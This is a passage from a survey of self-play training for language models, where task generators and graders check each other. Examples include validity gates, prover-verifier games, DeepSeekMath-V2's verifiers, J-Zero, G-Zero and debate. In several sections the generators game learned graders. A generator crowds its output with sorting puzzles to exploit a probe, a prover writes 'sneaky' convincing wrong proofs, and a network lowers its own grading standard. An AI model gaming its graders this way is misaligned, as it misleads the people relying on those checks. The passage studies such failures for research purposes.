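Relaxing the gate later didn't help either. One run kept the gate strict for 150 steps, then let 5% of the invalid programs through. By step 450, its accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% under the strict gate. This is hard to reconcile with the 66.8% from a run that let 5% through from the start, and suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

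With the strict gate, fewer than 1% of the generated tasks entered the pool late in training, mainly because few were of suitable difficulty for the solver. The model kept learning for a while from tasks already in the pool, then stopped improving at around step 440. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time instead of loosening the gate.

### Paying for difficulty only after a validity check

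A gate can also change what the task generator learns to write. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, describe VHG, in which the task generator writes each problem x together with a reference answer y. A checker V accepts or rejects the pair, and the task generator's reward is

R(x, y) = 1 − (solver's accuracy) if V accepts the pair, and 0 otherwise.

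An impossible problem earns nothing, as does a sound problem with a wrong reference answer.

Finding antiderivatives suits this scheme because the checker only has to differentiate. The task generator proposes a function f as the problem and F as its antiderivative, and a computer algebra program tests whether F′ = f. In one example, the seed was −1/x and the generated problem was

∫ (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|)) / x² dx

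The problem's answer is F(x) = −sin(ln|x|)/x, which is the seed multiplied by sin(ln|x|). Deriving the problem from F takes one line with the quotient rule, but finding F from the problem alone requires guessing where the problem came from. The task generator can therefore produce problems that it couldn't have solved, along with their answers.

Lai and colleagues call this a *hard* checker. For general mathematics they used a *soft* checker: fixed rules reject problems that are malformed, copied or missing answers, and a language-model judge assesses the rest. One problem generated from a seed about the divisors of 6! is to count the divisors of 10! that are perfect squares (there are 30).

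The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both task generator and solver. The table shows the percentage of integration problems it solved at the first attempt. The first two tests come from the AntiderivBench benchmark, and the third is the researchers' own.

| Training | Competition | Qualifier | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 38.8 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
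| Ordinary GRPO with extra fine-tuning data | 42.9 | 66.6 | 57.4 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 30.5 | 62.0 | 51.0 |
| VHG, three rounds | 51.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 |

VHG beat R-Zero by 13 to 21 points, but this comparison exaggerates the gate's benefit. R-Zero starts without any problems, while VHG's task generator starts from textbook problems and trains on examples of how to write new ones. The better of the two ordinary GRPO runs is a fairer comparison, and VHG beat it by about 8 points on each test. With the soft checker, VHG raised the average over a range of mathematics tests from 56.8% to 69.0% and beat R-Zero on all of them except grade-school word problems.

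The task generator learned to write valid problems before it learned to write hard ones. In the first 50 steps of integration training, the share of its problems that were valid rose from 31% to 65%, and the valid ones became slightly easier. By step 200, 76% were valid, and the solver's success rate on valid problems had fallen from 42% to 18%.

VHG can also keep problems that the solver never gets right, which made up 8.7% of everything the task generator wrote in the third round. R-Zero can't label such problems because its answer key comes from the solver. But VHG's task generator earns its highest reward for these problems, even though in GRPO a problem that every attempt fails gives the solver no training signal. The validity check keeps the task generator from being rewarded for invalid problems that only appear hard, but it doesn't ensure that the solver can learn from the hard problems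 that pass.

The task generator trains against the soft checker, which is a language-model judge, so it may also learn to write invalid problems that the checker accepts. A differentiation check is much harder to exploit this way.

### Do the reference answers have to be right?

VHG rejects any problem with a wrong reference answer. Experiments in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this may throw away useful problems. The paper's method, SOAR, doesn't check the generated problems. It rewards the task generator when practising on them makes the solver better at real problems.

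They collected competition mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. One copy of the model wrote sets of 64 questions with answers, and another copy trained on each set for 10 steps. The reward for a set was

R = accuracy after training − accuracy before training

measured on 64 of the hard problems, whose correct answers were known. The solver then went back to its earlier state before practising on the next set, unless the recent rewards averaged more than one percentage point, in which case the improved solver became the new starting point. The task generator never saw the hard problems.

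Training directly on the hard problems barely helped because the solver almost never succeeded, which left almost no correct answers to reinforce. Training on the generated questions made the solver about four times as likely to succeed on its first attempt at the hard problems from MATH, and twice as likely on those from HARP, another collection of competition problems. Both success rates started very low because the researchers had selected problems that the model couldn't solve.

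Most of the generated questions had wrong reference answers but still helped. Sundaram and colleagues found that a question's structure and whether it was well-posed mattered more than whether its answer was correct. This is evidence against requiring correct answers, but not against gates in general. The result fits the earlier finding that repairing R-Zero's invalid questions improved training, and the success of Pu's gate, which checks only that a question has a definite answer.

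Two features of SOAR probably limit the damage from wrong answers. Each practice run is short, with 10 steps of 8 questions, so mistakes have little time to build up. The reward also comes from real problems with correct answers, so a question set gets a lower reward if its mistakes harm the solver. R-Zero has no check outside the loop that would reveal whether a wrong label had done harm. A developer without real problems to test on therefore has more reason to insist on correct answers.

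The method takes a lot of compute because every reward requires training a solver. The rewards are also noisy. With 64 test problems, one extra success raises the score by 1.6 points, more than the average gain needed to promote the solver. Sundaram and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over several solvers trained on the same set.

### Steering tasks towards useful difficulty

A task can be valid and hard but teach nothing worthwhile. For example, Bailey's task generator learned to write theorems joined by "or" in Lean. SOAR avoids such tasks by measuring progress directly. Giving the task generator a real problem to work towards takes less compute.

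*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) uses 146 programming problems, called "goalposts", that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model had failed in 100 attempts, before and after several kinds of training. The task generator sees one goalpost and writes an easier version, which enters training if the solver succeeds on 30% to 70% of attempts. The generator then writes a harder version of that easier problem without seeing the goalpost again, and the solver must succeed on 10% to 50% of attempts. The method also rejects programs that are unsafe or give varying outputs, and problems that closely resemble earlier ones.

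In one case, the goalpost problem is to find how far a man in iron armour can walk through a grid of magnets, where he gets stuck next to any magnet. The easier version is to find the largest connected open area in a maze, and the harder one adds diagonal moves. Both require exploring connected cells, as the goalpost does, but neither includes the rule about getting stuck. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether these stepping stones lead towards the goalpost, and that models often copy its story instead of its central idea.

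Across three training runs, the solver solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once. The individual runs solved 6, 3 and 3. In most cases, the solver solved a goalpost at one point in training and missed it at the next. When the task generator aimed for hard problems without the easier step, the solver solved only 2 across three runs. On new problems, the share solved within 20 attempts was 33.7%, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero and 33.1% for training on real problems. The goalposts helped, but training on generated tasks was only about as good as training on real ones.

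Both methods have to run the solver many times to measure difficulty. In software engineering, where an attempt can take tens of minutes, this makes training a task generator impractical. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, replace most of those attempts with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They ran the solver on one large batch of tasks, then trained the probe to predict which tasks the solver would get right in one to three of eight attempts. The generator receives the probe's score for each valid task and a fixed penalty for each invalid one. The activations come from a frozen copy of the original model, so the generator can't raise its score by changing its own activations.

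On programming puzzles for a 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of tasks in the target range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% with the probes. Running the real solver during training raised it to only 14.0% and took 53,700 attempts instead of 22,600. For bugs planted in unfamiliar software projects, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6% with the probes. Their balanced accuracy was only 59% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%, so a weak signal can apparently still shift the average task in the right direction.

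But a probe is also a learned grader, and the generator learned to exploit it. The share of programming puzzles about sorting, the most common topic, rose from 32% to 74%. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced this only to 69%, and the share of tasks in the target range fell to 17.3%. Wolf and colleagues measured how often the solver succeeded on the new tasks, but not whether training on them improved it. A solver that practises mostly sorting would presumably improve mostly at sorting.

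A second model can also help find useful tasks. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains a model to repair software, using verified gaps between it and a teacher model. The teacher doesn't have to be better overall. On 688 tasks, a student improved from 195 successes to 208 with a teacher that had only 192.

### Solutions that a weaker grader can follow

The same restriction can apply to answers. A right answer is of limited use if the grader can't tell that it is right, and training for correctness alone can make answers harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

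The researchers, then at OpenAI, wanted solutions with two properties. *Completeness* means that the generator's solutions are right and the grader accepts them, which requires a true-accept rate of 1. *Soundness* means that the grader rejects every wrong solution, including the most misleading ones that a comparable generator can find when trying to fool it, which requires a false-accept rate of 0.

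To approach this, they trained a small grader (the "verifier") against a larger generator (the "prover") in rounds:

1. The grader learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using an answer key and solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The generator then trains in two roles, depending on its instructions. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for solutions that are right and convince the grader, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that are wrong and convince it.
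3. Solutions from both roles, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones, go into the grader's training data for the next round.

Over the rounds, sneaky solutions took longer to find and their mistakes became subtler. The helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge, although no people took part in the training. By the end, people judged them as accurately as they had judged the original model's solutions, and the helpful generator was considerably more accurate than the original model.

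The method worked with graders that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the generator's training computation. Training became unstable when the grader had used a ten-thousandth, and when the grader was as large as the generator, it stopped getting harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a generator can predict the mistakes of a grader like itself, but they couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause.

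Making solutions readable lowered accuracy, a loss the researchers call the *legibility tax*. The helpful generator solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by using two models. The first is trained only to be correct. The second, the "translator", rewrites the first model's solutions so that a small grader can check them, and has to keep the same final answer. The translator loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing.

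In Kim and Lee's tests, the first model solved 57.0% of the problems and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Their version of the original method reached only 22.3%. This is a far larger shortfall than Kirchner and colleagues found, and Kim and Lee suggest it may be partly because their version had no room to reason before writing the solution. The original method was meant to make solutions easier for people to judge, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether their translations did this.

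Both studies used answer keys to train the grader, on arithmetic that a program can mark without it. Developers would most want readable solutions to problems that have no answer key, but neither study shows that the generator would also write readable solutions to those problems. Even when a solution is readable, the grader still has to judge it and can be wrong.

### Proofs that a computer can check

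Formal proof removes the need for that judgment. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and what came before. The check doesn't depend on why a step is useful or whether the theorem is plausible.

Lean's verdict doesn't become less reliable as problems get harder. A harder theorem may need a longer proof, which takes longer to check, but the kernel checks each step in the same way. A language-model judge accepts more wrong answers from stronger generators because their mistakes are harder to detect, whereas the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, however subtle the gap. The base-rate problem also disappears, because the false-accept rate is zero. Even if a generator proves only one theorem in a million attempts, the one proof that Lean accepts is valid.

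In November 2026, machine checking let mathematicians confirm a proof that nobody had read. The number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof as Lean code with a four-page note and no paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The code is 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

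They checked that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, that the code compiled, that the theorem it proved was exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. To check the proof, they used Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, some written in other programming languages, because a bug in a single checker could let a false proof through.

The first and third checks matter because a Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, which may not be what its author meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who wants to show that two natural numbers a and b are equal might write the goal as a − b = 0. In Lean, this means only that a is no larger than b, which may be much easier to prove. The kernel would correctly accept a proof, but that proof wouldn't show that the numbers are equal.

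If a generator may choose its own formal statement of a problem, training favours weak statements, because an accidentally weak statement is easier to prove and earns the same reward. A person therefore needs to read each statement, though not its proof, unless there is a trustworthy way to compare the statement with one that people have already read.

This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of it that experts had examined. The communities put this statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, then used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Nobody had to trust the definitions in the 17 million lines. A theorem in a new area would need new definitions, and experts would have to check each one that its statement depends on.

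### What strict checks leave out

A strict gate rejects work that no available check covers, however good the work is. Pu's gate rejects any program that uses random numbers freely, including useful simulations. VHG's integration checker works by differentiating an antiderivative, so it can't accept a problem whose correct answer is that no elementary antiderivative exists. Checks written for a specific task also reject some valid work they are supposed to cover, as the model-written checking programs in VerifierBench did.

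A model trained this way practises only work that can be checked. Lai and colleagues found that models trained on integration problems also improved on tests in other fields, including graduate-level science and predicting what programs print. But those tests have definite answers too, so they don't show whether training on checkable problems improves a model's advice or research plans.

Developers can sometimes apply this rule to more tasks by breaking them into parts that can be checked separately. A climate model's code can pass tests and its equations can pass a units check, but neither shows that the model includes the processes that matter. Someone might be able to formalise a few steps of a philosophical argument, but the dispute is usually about whether the premises are true. Requiring every part to be checkable would keep almost all such work out of training, while accepting partly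 checkable work would leave a fallible grader to judge the rest.

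## Retraining the grader as the generator improves

The filters and formats described so far keep the generator's work within a fixed grader's range. A developer can instead move that range by retraining the grader on the kind of work the generator now produces. One reason to do this is that judges lose accuracy on answers from newer generators, as Singh and colleagues found. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports a similar decline within a single training run. When the grader stayed fixed, its error rate rose as the generator improved, and the generator did worse on all five tests than when the researchers also updated the grader.

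Retraining requires new examples with correct labels, and the old grader can't supply them. If it accepts a fluent proof with a gap in the middle and that verdict becomes the label, retraining teaches the grader to accept the same gap more confidently. *CoVerRL* (2026) replaces outside labels with majority-vote pseudo-labels that the grader has filtered. A better grader should remove more wrong labels, which should improve the generator and then the next set of labels. But nothing in this loop corrects a wrong answer that wins the vote and passes the grader. Most other methods therefore get at least some labels from experts, a more thorough checking procedure, or knowledge of how each answer was produced.

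### Training a grader of proofs

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. The model writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which can't be graded with an answer key or Lean. The paper *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a grader, the "verifier", along with the model.

They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs on three levels:

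- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, lists any faults it finds and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, its reward is

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Giving 0.5 to a proof worth 0 therefore earns half the reward.

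This reward depends on the score but not on the faults the verifier lists. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because step 6 divides by a quantity that might be zero. A verifier that gives it 0 because of an imaginary mistake in step 2 still earns full reward. Its criticism wouldn't help a generator repair the proof, and a verifier that invents faults may well reject sound proofs.

Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. They trained a second model, the "meta-verifier", to predict these quality scores, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its prediction:

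R_V = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta

The verifier now gets no reward for reporting the imaginary mistake in step 2 if the meta-verifier correctly identifies that step as correct. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier produced both these quality figures and the reward, so some of the increase may come from analyses that get higher scores from the meta-verifier without being better. This is the usual problem with training against a learned grader.

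### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Graders often reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts judged each proof and located any errors. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55% for reasons that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had wrong or incomplete reasons. The gap between the two rates averaged 12 percentage points across the 11 models tested.

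Kong and colleagues also trained an open model with 35 billion parameters as a grader, using about 2,000 expert annotations. The table shows how well it graded 94 held-out proofs as they added each part of their method. These figures count only the verdicts.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
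| Rewarded for the reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting only if eight checks agree | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the reasons raised the share of invalid proofs rejected by about 5 points, which is only a few proofs in a test this small. The fourth row shows a side effect of retraining on hard cases. The experts had annotated proofs that a grader was unsure about, and most of those were flawed, so training on more of them made the grader reject more proofs, both valid and invalid. To restore the balance, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, then added about 1,200 repaired proofs that stronger models had judged correct. Any developer who collects labels mainly where the grader struggles could have the same problem.

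Graders also report errors in correct work. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested three ordinary grading methods on 21 research-level proofs. The methods passed some invalid proofs and repeatedly reported nonexistent gaps in some valid ones.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

As DeepSeek's generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find and expert labelling became slower. Shao and colleagues first helped the experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses for each proof. They then noticed that the experts were mostly checking whether the listed faults were real, which is the meta-verifier's job and is easier than finding faults from scratch. They automated the labelling as follows:

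1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier writes m reviews. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses giving the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

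Suppose n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2. Five analyses give a proof 1, one gives it 0.5, and two give it 0 because of a gap in step 4. If four of the five reviews confirm one of the analyses that gave 0, and three of five confirm the other, both are valid and the label is 0. If the reviews confirm only one of them, there is a confirmed fault but fewer than the k = 2 valid analyses needed, so the proof is discarded or goes to an expert. If the reviews confirm none of the three analyses that scored the proof below 1, the label is 1.

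The labels can be more accurate than the verifier's individual verdicts because much more computation goes into them. Suppose a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding a certain fatal flaw, and the reviews are always right. With eight analyses and k = 2, the procedure has a 50% chance of correctly labelling the proof 0, a 34% chance of setting it aside and a 17% chance of wrongly labelling it 1. With 32 analyses, the chance of the correct label is over 99%. Training on these labels can then teach the verifier to find, in a single analysis, flaws that it previously needed many analyses to find.

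Repeated checking still can't catch a flaw that the verifier always misses, so the procedure labels a proof with such a flaw 1 and adds it to the training data. Automatic labelling can extend the verifier's range to flaws it sometimes catches, but it can also make the verifier more confident that proofs with flaws it always misses are correct. Sending uncertain proofs to experts doesn't help, because these proofs don't look uncertain.

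In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement with experts, but they give no figures.

### Who marked DeepSeekMath-V2's results

The generator's reward came mainly from the verifier's score for its proof. The generator also had to assess its own proof, because it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. If the verifier scores the proof s, the generator scores itself s′ and the meta-verifier rates the self-assessment q, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

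0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·q

A generator scores 0.24 if it writes a worthless proof but describes the flaws accurately, and 0 if it claims the same proof is perfect. It scores 1 only if the proof is correct and its self-assessment is accurate.

For the main competition results, the generator wrote and revised many proofs for each problem, and mathematicians marked the highest-scoring ones. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four problems and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts also marked its answers to IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems.

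The verifier scored the other results. On 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, by majority vote of eight analyses from the final verifier. But DeepSeek's generator had been trained to score well with this line of verifiers and the other models hadn't, so the comparison probably favours it. The verifier's scores also showed that proofs of 2024 olympiad shortlist problems improved with repeated revision.

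The expert-marked results show that a learned grader can support training on difficult proofs, but Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a grader that wasn't retrained, so we can't tell how much the retraining contributed.

### Labels from how an answer was made

Answers to open-ended tasks like writing and advice may have no fault for a second model to confirm. *J-Zero*, published in August 2026, gets its labels from how answers are produced. A task generator and a solver compete as in R-Zero, but a learned reward model acts as judge. In each round, the researchers train the task generator for 5 steps, the solver for 15 and the judge for 8.

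The judge learns from equal numbers of two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the solver and the task generator both answer a task, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver has trained to answer tasks well. In the second, the task generator splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the task generator combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's answer to the whole task. In one example, the task generator splits planning a family holiday in Paris into parts that include choosing transport, hotels and daily activities.

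If J(x, y) is the judge's raw score for answer y to task x, y⁺ is the answer labelled better and y⁻ is the other, training minimises the average of

−log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss is 0.31 if the judge scores the answer labelled better one point above the other, and 1.31 if the judge scores that answer one point below. The labels never depend on the judge's own scores, so this avoids the circularity of training the judge on its own verdicts.

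The researchers tested J-Zero on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models. It scored on average 4.2 points higher than R-Zero on tests with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on open-ended ones. With the 4B model, J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, while R-Zero and another baseline, G-Zero, peaked after two.

Retraining the judge explains only part of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero. With a frozen judge, the 4B model did about as well for three rounds and then levelled off. It finished 1.7 points lower on the checkable tests, about a third of that lead, and 4.4 points lower on the open-ended ones, just over half of it. Language models marked the open-ended tests, so the larger gain depends partly on other models' judgments. J-Zero improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by only 1.9 points on the checkable tests and 0.4 on the open-ended ones.

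### Are the labels right?

J-Zero's labels are correct only if the solver's answer really is better than the task generator's. To check this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the pairs from each round in both orders, and dropped ties. The solver's answer won 88% of the time in the first round, falling to about 66% later. The researchers attribute the fall to harder tasks, which neither model answers well.

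The other assumption, that the combined answer beats the one-shot answer, was mostly false at first. It held only 21% of the time in the first round, and less than half the time until the fourth. Splitting up a task doesn't help if the solver can't yet answer the parts. The figure later rose to between 70% and 80%.

If Claude's verdicts are correct, only about 55% of the judge's labels were right in the first round, barely better than chance, because it trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pair. The researchers argue that one kind takes over as the other weakens, but nothing in the method removes the bad pairs early on. The bad labels may have done little harm because the judge started out as a ready-made reward model and received only eight training steps per round. The early labels don't seem to have helped much either, since the frozen judge did just as well for the first three rounds.

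The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The largest gain, from 85.1% to 89.9%, was on pairs in which the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one. This is some evidence that the judge didn't simply learn to prefer the longer or more elaborate style that a combined answer might have.

A developer can also test each new grader before using it. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a new grader replaces the current one only if it does better on its weakest category of comparisons, wins more held-out comparisons than it loses, and doesn't get much worse in any category. A rule like this might have blocked some of J-Zero's early updates. But the comparisons stay the same, so they can't show whether the new grader handles mistakes the generator has only recently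 started to make.

### G-Zero has no judge to retrain

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge. The task generator writes a question and a short hint, and the solver answers the question with and without the hint. Training then makes the solver more likely to give the hinted answer and less likely to give the unhinted one when it sees only the question.

The task generator's reward is based on how much the hint changes the solver's mind. For the answer written without the hint,

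δ = average over its tokens of [log π(token | question) − log π(token | question, hint)]

where tokens are the words or word fragments the model writes, and π is the solver's probability for each one given the text before it. If the hint lowers every token's probability from 50% to 40%, δ is log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. An easy question gives a low δ because the solver would have answered in much the same way regardless, and so does an uninformative hint. The reward also includes penalties for long hints and repeated questions.

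A misleading hint can also produce a high δ, because the formula measures how much the hint changes the answer, not whether the answer improves. When training the solver, the researchers keep only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a hint that changes the answer a lot may give away the solution. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the solver approaches the best possible one, but the guarantee weakens as more of the hinted answers are worse than the unhinted ones. G-Zero does not use a judge, but like J-Zero it depends on an assumption about which answer is better.

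The gains were small. After two rounds, the average score over seven measures rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for an 8B Qwen3 model and from 42.8 to 43.9 for an 8B Llama model. In J-Zero's comparison, G-Zero improved the two Qwen models' open-ended scores by 1.3 and 2.1 points, while J-Zero improved them by 11.2 and 10.2. But J-Zero's judge had learned from a large set of preferences before the experiment began, and G-Zero had no such help.

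### One network as generator and grader

Using the same network as generator and grader saves running a second model, and the grader then changes whenever the generator does. But the change may make its grading worse. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft-SVeRL*, using instructions whose requirements a program can check so that they could compare the network's verdicts with the truth.

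A language model first turns each instruction into a checklist. An instruction that asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel" becomes three items. The model writes a response, then answers yes or no on whether the response meets each item. The share of yes answers determines the reward.

When the network, a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, was trained on its own verdicts, its score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Its verdicts had drifted towards "yes" for almost everything, which Dash and colleagues call *always-yes collapse* and attribute to two causes.

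One is shared blind spots, since the network tends to be overconfident about the responses it finds easiest to write. The other comes from sharing parameters. The average reward is

sum over responses y of π(y) · r(y)

where π(y) is the probability of writing y and r(y) is its score. With a separate grader, training can raise the average only by changing π, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. With a shared network, an update can also raise r, so that the same responses score higher. Making the grader more lenient may be easier than writing better responses, and the measured reward rises either way.

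Another of their experiments suggests that the shared parameters were the main cause of the collapse. When a fixed copy of the starting network did the grading, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it began, so this weak grader neither improved the generator nor made it collapse.

To fix this, the network votes on each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy. It also trains as a grader on examples with known verdicts, and on its own recent responses when its votes were clear (at least 75% or at most 37.5% yes). A penalty makes it less likely to vote yes on items that received some yes votes in responses that failed the checklist as a whole.

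With labelled examples, three votes per item and the penalty, the score reached 74.8%. It rose to 75.6% with a weaker penalty, to 76.3% with the network's own responses added, and to 77.0% with eight votes instead of three. Separate, larger graders scored 84.2% and 85.0%, but those runs lasted 500 steps and the stabilised ones only 100. Because the stabilised runs were so short, it isn't clear that the fix prevents collapse over a run as long as the one that fell by 19 points. The fix also depends on examples with known verdicts, so the network still doesn't supply all its own labels.

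When one network both generates and grades, training it on reliable labels can degrade the generator. *V_1* (2026) describes this risk for programming problems, where test cases show whether a solution is right. If the grader earns reward for correctly marking pairs of wrong solutions, the network may start to write empty or obviously wrong ones because these are the easiest to mark.

DeepSeekMath-V2 also ends up as a single model that writes and checks proofs, but DeepSeek trained the two skills in turn. In each round, it first trained the verifier on labelled proofs, then trained a copy of the verifier to write proofs, with the original grading them. The generator's updates therefore couldn't make the verifier more lenient.

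### Written feedback from experts

If experts have time to judge only a little of the work, a developer can use their feedback to update the grader during training. Ye and Benton tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) on two tasks without exact answers. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. In both tasks, the grader was based on the same model as the generator.

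They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved:

(score reached − starting score) / (score after training on the expert's marks − starting score)

with the expert giving all the scores. Training directly on the expert's marks raised the stories' score by 39 points out of 100, but took on the order of 100,000 marked outputs. Training against the weaker grader alone, with no updates, achieved 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for research plans before the expert's scores began to fall.

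One way Ye and Benton updated the grader was to change its instructions. Whenever the expert's scores started to fall, they collected new feedback and used it to write a better rubric. This achieved about 35% of the possible improvement on both tasks, which for research plans was no better than leaving the grader alone. Rubrics after the first added little. New instructions did not make the grader reliable again once the generator had learned to exploit it.

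Fine-tuning the grader worked much better. Every few hundred steps, the expert reviewed new outputs, and the grader was trained to reproduce the expert's full reviews, including the reasoning. For stories, this method achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert reviews than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For research plans, it achieved all of the improvement with 10 times fewer.

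The grader needed the expert's written comments. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores, from as many reviews as the most expensive version, failed within 200 steps of every update, while one trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both. A score shows that a story is weak, but a comment that its ending contradicts its opening also gives the grader a flaw to look for in other stories. Kong and colleagues similarly found that rewarding a grader's reasons as well as its verdict made it better at catching errors in proofs.

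Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was a language model, which may be easier for another language model to imitate than a person would be. The expert also judged the research plans by reading them, so the scores don't show whether the experiments would have worked. Even the reduced amount of reviewing is large. Of the two versions that succeeded on research plans, the one that needed fewer reviews began with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. If a human expert needed 20 minutes for each 1,000-word plan, the first 3,000 reviews would take 1,000 hours.

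## Getting sound verdicts from a grader weaker than the model it marks

When the generator's work is beyond every available expert, nobody can label examples for retraining the grader. A developer can instead leave the grader unchanged and help it with each verdict. The developer can also train the generator only on work that the grader can judge, and rely on the skill carrying over to work that it can't.

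### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue about a question in front of a human judge. The judge decides which model gave the more truthful and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The debaters improve through self-play while the judge stays the same. Debate gives the grader an opponent's objections, whereas prover-verifier games train a generator to write solutions that a small grader can follow.

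OpenAI illustrated the idea with a question about the best place for a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge can check how long a passport takes, even though they can't compare every destination in the world.

The debate proposal assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge that can only run a quick check on a proposed solution can settle questions in the class NP, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. PSPACE is probably much larger than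 NP.

One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. To check a winning strategy directly, the judge would have to examine its answer to every possible reply by the opponent. If two perfect players play the game, the judge only has to follow that one game and see who wins. Real debaters aren't perfect, though, and the judge of an argument can be wrong about who won.

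### Training a critic along with the generator

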